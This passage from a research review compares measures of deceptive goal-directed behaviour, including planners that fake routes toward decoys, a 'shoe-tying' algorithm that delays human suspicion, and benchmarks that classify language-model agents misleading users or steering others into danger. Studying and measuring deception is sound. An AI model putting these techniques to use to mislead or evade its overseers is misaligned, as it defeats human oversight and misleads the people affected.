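Suspicion needs a separate measure because an observer can be suspicious without believing in any particular goal. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, generate plans that should make people suspicious and test when they do. Some of the goals in their framework are "risky", meaning that the observer fears the agent might achieve them. They define three kinds of behaviour:

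- **Obfuscation** keeps a risky goal about as probable as some other goal.
- **Loitering** is aimless movement or waiting near a risky goal, at about the distance where that goal would become the most probable one.
- **Deception** keeps some other goal at least as probable as the real one.

The categories overlap. If the true goal on the shared grid were risky, the first six steps of Route B would count as both obfuscation and deception. If the decoy were risky, an agent pacing beside it on Route C would appear to be loitering, even though the pacing improves the route's mean belief score.

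A "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone, produces the deception. The agent goes halfway to its real goal, takes an efficient path to a random place that isn't a goal, and repeats this until it is so close to its real goal that this goal is the most probable.

Thirty people watched videos of robots in a warehouse, robots in a hospital, and trucks and planes carrying chemicals, giving 430 valid trials. They could press "Suspicious", then "Stop", or press "Safe" to end the video. The table gives the share of trials in which they pressed "Suspicious" and averages for the trials in which they used the relevant buttons.

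| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Steps before suspicion | Distance to nearest risky goal at that point | Steps from suspicion to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct path to a risky goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

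People marked the direct path to a risky goal most often, so they must sometimes have pressed the button because they recognized a danger rather than because they were unsure of the agent's motives. The time between suspicion and stopping is a better sign of uncertainty, and it was longest for loitering. Part of that difference comes from the design, because the loitering agent wandered near the goal for a fixed number of steps, which gave people more time to hesitate.

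Deception delayed suspicion by 14 steps compared with the direct path to a risky goal, but the agent was only about 3 steps closer to a risky goal when people became suspicious. Much of the delay was time spent on detours. Masters and Sardina described this difference between deceiving longer and deceiving further in 2017. When obfuscation and deception were combined, the reduction in distance to a risky goal was statistically significant.

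The participants knew that the agents might be dangerous and that the agents were aware of being watched. This probably helps explain why the participants marked almost a quarter of the direct paths to safe goals as suspicious and stopped 13 per cent of them. An observer may also use evidence other than the path. Le and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, combined people's actions with where they looked and reported promising results in two competitive or navigational games.

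### The same route at the first and tenth encounter

A small extension of the shared example shows how experience can reverse a score. Suppose the observer thinks that, with probability q, the agent is bluffing and starts out exactly as an honest agent with the other goal would. If p is the naive observer's belief in the true goal, the new belief is

(1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p).

At the first encounter q is 0.1, as if the observer had already seen one bluff in ten journeys. After each encounter the observer learns the true goal and adds the journey to this count. The agent bluffs every time, taking Route C or its mirror image. For each encounter, the table gives the belief the observer would have in the true goal if the agent took six steps of each route.

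| Encounter | q | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An observer who has to send a guard after step 6 responds to Route C by sending the guard to the decoy at the first encounter and to the true goal at the tenth. The regret for Route C changes from 0.5 to −0.5 although the agent makes the same moves. The regret for Route A changes in the opposite direction, so by the tenth encounter the honest route misleads the observer. A deceptiveness score therefore depends on the observer and the history as well as the sequence of actions.

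Route B's score doesn't change in this example because a bluff that starts straight up looks the same as an honest start. Ambiguity also stayed effective longer than exaggeration in Dragan and colleagues' repeated games. But if the agent goes straight up only when its goal is on the right, a network like Cao and colleagues' could learn to predict the goal from that opening.

The earlier journeys matter even if they deceived nobody. If the agent had bluffed in only four of the first nine encounters and been honest in the other five, q would be 0.26 at the tenth, and Route C would still lower the belief in the true goal to 0.29. Honest rounds probably helped Dragan and colleagues' robot in the same way, and adding up the scores of separate journeys would miss this benefit. In *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) make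 the related objection that existing metrics suit only "singular acts of deception". They want a military planner to choose the reaction it needs from an opponent, work out which beliefs would cause that reaction, and revise the plan as the opponent responds.

An observer might also know the agent's strategy without having met the agent. In Rostobaya and colleagues' Bayesian game, the defender expects deception and updates its beliefs using how often each type of attacker would make the observed move. If the agent on the grid tosses a coin to decide which side to climb on, an observer who knows about the coin has a mean belief of 0.72 in the true goal on Route C, compared with 0.32 for the naive observer. If the observer knows that the agent *always* starts towards the wrong goal, the mean is 1, because the first step reveals the true goal.

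This kind of observer can also leave a route without a belief-based score. Bayes' rule doesn't define the observer's beliefs after a move that no type of agent was expected to make, and Rostobaya and colleagues' definition of equilibrium leaves the defender's beliefs unspecified in that case. If an agent began by stepping down from (0,0), for example, the analyst would have to decide what the observer would then believe before scoring the route.

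## Comparing the measures

The table below lists the scores of Routes A, B and C. Every score that depends on beliefs uses the naive observer with b = 0.5. Task regret is for a guard who leaves after step 6.

Only the measure in the last row is new. Fang and colleagues, whose 2026 planner can steer teams of agents, use an alignment score based on the agent's heading rather than an observer's beliefs. At each step, the score is the angle between the agent's movement and the direction of the true goal, minus the angle between its movement and the direction of the decoy. The path's score is the average of these differences, in radians.

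| Measure | Source | More deceptive if | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief in the true goal | Dragan and colleagues | lower | 0.944 | 0.655 | 0.322 |
| Extent | Masters and Sardina | higher | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Density | Masters and Sardina | higher | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean simulation | Masters and Sardina | higher | −0.89 | −0.31 | 0.36 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | Masters and Sardina | higher | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
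| Exaggeration cost | Savas and colleagues | lower | 17.9 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| Ambiguity cost | Savas and colleagues | lower | 15.8 | 4.3 | 21.8 |
| Deceptive quantity | Price and colleagues | higher | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Deception score | Price and colleagues | higher | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of changes in log belief | Aitchison and colleagues | higher | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Mean distance from the truth (bits) | Godfrey-Smith | higher | 0.09 | 0.67 | 2.65 |
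| Bananas lost to the cautious Eater | Rostobaya and colleagues | lower | 9 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Bananas lost to the naive Eater | Rostobaya and colleagues | lower | 10 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Task regret | Abdulhai and colleagues | higher | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Belief regret | Abdulhai and colleagues | higher | −4.4 | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| Belief misalignment | Abdulhai and colleagues | higher | −0.048 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
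| Alignment score | Fang and colleagues | higher | −1.15 | −1.26 | −0.87 |

The direction given for the alignment score follows the printed formula, in which a positive value means the agent is heading more towards the decoy. Fang and colleagues describe the opposite direction in their text, and report that all 500 of their exaggerated paths scored below zero, as they expected. But Route C also scores below zero with the printed formula, because its last seven steps point straight at the true goal and directly away from the decoy. A negative score therefore doesn't indicate exaggeration, unless the formula has a misprint.

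### Where the scores agree and where they split

Route A is the least deceptive route, or ties for least, in every row except two. The ambiguity cost ranks Route C lowest by design. The alignment score ranks Route B as less deceptive than the direct route, which looks more like a fault. It does so because Route B's last four steps lead directly away from the decoy, and each counts as much as a step can. By then the agent has already kept the observer uncertain for six steps.

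The measures disagree most about Route B. Its extent is the greatest possible on the grid, but its deceptive quantity is zero and its task regret is neutral. The scores differ because Masters and Sardina count a tie between goals as deceptive, Price and colleagues count any step on a shortest path as truthful, and task regret compares the observer with someone who saw nothing. Since the choice of measure determines whether ambiguity counts as deception, an analyst has to decide that question before choosing one.

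Route C ranks above Route B in eleven rows, below it in three and level with it in three. This majority is weaker than it seems, because mean belief, simulation, exaggeration cost and belief regret are all calculated from the same column of beliefs and, with two goals, are almost the same quantity. Route B ranks higher on the cautious Eater's score, which is more independent.

### Six tests

Some disagreements between the measures reflect different ideas of deception, but others come from features that nobody would want in a score. Six tests help to tell the two kinds apart.

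Dividing a step can change a score even when the path and the observer's beliefs at each place stay the same. Suppose the map divides each of Route C's six upward steps into two half-steps. The mean belief in the true goal drops from 0.322 to 0.247, because the climb now supplies 12 of the 22 positions instead of 6 of the 16. Extent stays at 6. Weighting each belief by time, as Dragan and colleagues' integral does, removes the problem with the mean. Belief misalignment has an equivalent fault in conversations because it divides by the number of statements. A seller can halve the score by splitting every statement in two, even if the buyer ends up with the same beliefs.

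Ten pointless round trips beside the decoy make Route C look more deceptive by mean belief, simulation, deceptive quantity and belief regret. They also raise its alignment score from −0.87 to −0.21. Extent and density don't change. Task regret rises from −0.5 to 0 if the agent on Route A paces at the start until the guard has left, but this delay serves a purpose, because it forces the guard to guess.

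**An irrelevant goal.** This example adds a third possible goal at (0,−10), directly below the start and, like the other two, 10 steps away. None of the routes goes near it. With equal priors, the observer initially gives it a probability of one third, but after six steps of any route that probability is less than 0.3 per cent. The table shows each score with two goals and then with three.

| Measure | Route A | Route B | Route C |
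|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief in the true goal | 0.944 → 0.912 | 0.655 → 0.642 | 0.322 → 0.317 |
| Extent | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| Mean simulation | −0.89 → −0.86 | −0.31 → −0.31 | 0.36 → 0.34 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.78 → 0.88 | 0.46 → 0.56 |
| Exaggeration cost | 17.9 → 17.7 | 12.1 → 12.1 | 9.3 → 9.6 |
| Ambiguity cost | 15.8 → 31.0 | 4.3 → 20.7 | 21.8 → 49.0 |
| Deceptive quantity | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
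| Task regret | −0.5 → −0.67 | 0 → −0.17 | 0.5 → 0.33 |
| Belief regret | −4.4 → −5.8 | −1.5 → −3.1 | 2.8 → 0.3 |

The routes keep the same order in every row, but some of the scores change their meaning. On Route B, the ambiguity cost is almost five times as high as before. The observer is still undecided between the same two goals but is now also sure that the agent isn't heading for the third, and the formula adds up to 2 units a step for that certainty. Under task regret, Route B changes from neutral to helpful because the guard's chance of guessing correctly without watching has fallen from a half to a third. Belief regret for Route C falls almost to zero, and another goal below the start would lower it to −1.0, classing the feint as informative.

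Giving the extra goal a very small prior would restore the old values, but Masters and Sardina assume equal priors, so whoever draws up the list of goals can influence the scores. Liu and colleagues also found that their deceptive agents misled human viewers more with five goals than with three, which they attributed to the greater number of false goals. Comparing scores from maps with different numbers of goals is therefore unsafe.

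**Different lengths.** Most scores that add up or average over steps fail when sequences differ in length. Extent passes because it measures progress. Task regret and the Eater's bananas pass because they measure what happens to somebody.

Only deceptive quantity, the deception score and the alignment score don't require a model of the observer. Deceptive quantity and the deception score each have the same value for Route C as for the path that overshoots the true goal's column.

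Simulation distinguishes false belief from doubt at each step, but entropy doesn't. When there are only two goals, a low belief in the true goal means that the observer confidently believes in the wrong one, but with more goals it can also mean that the observer is unsure which goal is true.

The next table gives the results.

| Measure | Step divided | Delay | Irrelevant goal | Different lengths | No observer model | False belief or doubt |
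|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief per step | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | two goals only |
| Extent | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Density | fail | pass | pass | equal steps only | fail | fail |
| Mean simulation | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | at each step |
| Mean entropy | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Exaggeration cost | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | at each step |
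| Ambiguity cost | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Deceptive quantity | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Deception score | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Sum of changes in log belief | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Task regret | pass | unless there is a deadline | fail | pass | fail | partly |
| Belief regret | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | two goals only |
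| Alignment score | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |

Extent passes four tests, the most of the measures compared, but a measure can pass tests without being useful. The sum of changes in log belief passes three largely because it gives every route the same score, and a formula that always returned zero would pass five.

An easy improvement would be to use the highest simulation on the path instead of the average. This gives 0 for Routes A and B, where the tie at the start is the highest point, and 0.91 for Route C. Dividing steps and pacing don't change it, and the third goal changes it by only about 0.0001. However, a feint lasting a single step can get the maximum score, so it would still need a second measure of how far or how long the deception lasts.

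### What recent papers measure

Papers from 2025 and 2026 do not use a common score. Cao and colleagues report three numbers: the observer's probability for the true goal, the length of the path relative to the shortest one, and the number of steps after the last deceptive point. On the grid, the length ratios for Routes A, B and C are 1, 1 and 1.6, and the step counts are 10, 4 and 4. Reporting the numbers separately avoids having to weigh deception against path length. But the step count, like density, can change when the map divides the same journey into steps differently.

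Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues first defined three categories of deception (diversionary, targeted and equivocal) in a 2024 paper on network defence. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, they turn each category into an objective for a planner. The objectives depend on how often the planner's policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The diversionary objective adds a bonus for differing from the honest policy's pattern of visits. The targeted objective subtracts a penalty for differing from a false pattern that the designer has chosen. The equivocal objective subtracts a penalty for visiting the real goal states and the decoy ones unequally. A parameter, β, sets the weight of the bonus or penalty.

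Their test has five agents on a computer network, some real and some decoys. An observer studies 500 records of their behaviour, infers what each agent is rewarded for, and attacks the one that seems most important. It scores 1 for attacking a real agent, −1 for attacking the decoy the designer wanted it to attack, and 0 for attacking any other decoy. The table gives some results over 100 runs with one real agent and an observer that uses a neural network.

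| Type of deception | β | Attacks on the real agent | Attacks on the chosen decoy | Attacks on other decoys | Observer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | none chosen | 100 | 0 |
| Diversionary | 0.9 | 42 | none chosen | 58 | 42 |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | 64 | 0 | −28 |
| Equivocal | 250 | 19 | 81 | 0 | −62 |
| Equivocal | 300 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

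The deception clearly works, and at suitable settings it reduces the agents' reward by less than 2 per cent. But the observer's total is a poor measure of it, because the total is 0 both when the observer never finds the real agent and when it finds it half the time. A larger β doesn't necessarily mean more deception either, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 increased the observer's correct attacks from 0 to 42. The 81 attacks on one decoy at β = 250 don't necessarily contradict the label "equivocal". The observer always attacks the most likely target, so it can attack the same one in most runs even if that target is only slightly more likely than the others. Its choice doesn't show how large the difference was.

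Recent tests of AI agents also tend to sort behaviour into categories. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use software tools, judges an agent's whole record. A record counts as deceptive if the agent tells the user something materially misleading about the task, the agent's actions or their results. Judges then assign one main mechanism, checking for falsification first, then equivocation, then concealment. Honest uncertainty doesn't count, and neither does silence unless the agent knew an important fact and left the user with a false understanding. "Equivocation" here describes what an agent tells someone, whereas "equivocal" in Kim and colleagues' work describes an observer's conclusion.

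*Four Bridges* (2026) uses an even more mechanical rule for a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly. The rule records how clearly that agent warned the others, from no signal to naming the room as the death room, and whether it steered anyone towards the room. Proposing that a particular agent go there counts as a deceptive act even if a warning comes before or after. Endorsing someone else's plan to send an agent there counts only if the agent gives no warning. A rule like this needs no observer model, and delay or a change in the number of messages has little effect on the result. But it can't rank two agents in the same class, and it doesn't establish that anyone was misled.

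Abdulhai and colleagues scored the same language-model dialogues from four tasks in several ways, and the ranking of the tasks depended on the measure. A bargaining task had the highest share of statements that a language-model judge labeled deceptive, at 0.395, compared with 0.170 for a charity appeal. But the charity appeal scored highest on belief misalignment, at 0.512, and bargaining scored lowest, at 0.362. The scores vary widely within each task, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the charity appeals contained the fewest false statements, which suggests that the speakers often misled their listeners without saying anything false.

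### How an empirical comparison could run

Studies that compare planners don't show which score is best, since a planner's search method can also improve its results. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, solved this problem for the opposite task of making a robot's goal easy to recognize. They filmed a robot arm making eight hand-designed reaches, stopped each video at four points, and asked 640 people which object the arm was reaching for. They calculated ten published legibility scores for the same 32 clips and compared each score's ranking with the viewers' accuracy. Testing the scores in pairs would have taken 45 experiments.

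The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Most of the correlations were around 0.5 in size. The highest was for a score calculated from people's guesses, which gave it an unfair advantage. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score did about as well as most of the others but ranked the clips rather differently, which suggests that it measures something the others don't.

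Several of the scores correlated negatively with accuracy because they penalize long movements, and a clip that shows more of a reach is both longer and easier to read. Conversely, any score that rises as the movement goes on will correlate positively with accuracy across clips stopped at different points, even if it doesn't distinguish a clear reach from a confusing one. A comparison of deception measures should therefore calculate correlations separately for each stopping time.

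Wallkotter and colleagues also showed two simulated reaches from three camera angles. The angle changed how well people guessed, but most of the scores were the same for all three views because they don't account for angle. Deception scores that assume a perfect view of the map would have the same weakness.

The same design would work for deception. Researchers would choose the sequences before calculating any scores, and include pairs that the measures rank differently, such as Routes B and C, Route C with and without pacing, and Route C and the overshoot. Some tasks should have no map, to test measures for general planning fairly. Each viewer would see one sequence, stopped at one time, and give a probability to every goal and to "none of these". Viewers would then choose where to send a guard. Half would receive a warning about deception.

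Asking for probabilities would separate false belief from doubt. Ayub and colleagues tried to separate them by adding a confusion score to their error score. The confusion score measures how much the viewer moves the slider, giving more weight to late movements. But an undecided viewer may leave the slider in the middle, and would then get a low confusion score.

A comparison should run several goal recognition programs on the same sequences: one that uses only position, one that adds up the whole history, the Mirroring program and a trained network. It must not test a score only against the program whose beliefs were used to compute it. A trial calculation on the grid shows why, using six routes: A, B, C, the padded versions of A and C, and the overshoot. The observer's error is 1 minus its belief in the true goal. The experienced observer has met a habitual bluffer 19 times and now expects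 a bluff with probability 0.69. Each figure is the rank correlation between a measure's deceptiveness ranking and the observer's error.

| Measure | Naive observer, step 6 | Naive observer, step 9 | Experienced observer, step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief in the true goal | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.96 |
| Extent | 0.82 | 0.70 | −0.82 |
| Deceptive quantity | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

Mean belief does best with the naive observer because it comes from that observer's own beliefs. With the experienced observer, every correlation changes sign, and the best measure becomes the worst. Averaging the two observers' results at step 6 would give zero for all three measures, so a study should report results for each observer separately.

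A real comparison would also need many more sequences. If clips from the same reach are not independent, Wallkotter and colleagues effectively had eight cases. With that few, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Sixty sequences would narrow it to roughly 0.3 to 0.7. More viewers would make each error rate more precise but wouldn't make up for having too few sequences.

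No published study appears to have ranked several deception scores against people's errors on one fixed set of paths, though some studies have done parts of this. Abdulhai and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings, but for dialogues. Price and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues each tested deceptive behaviour on more than one kind of observer.
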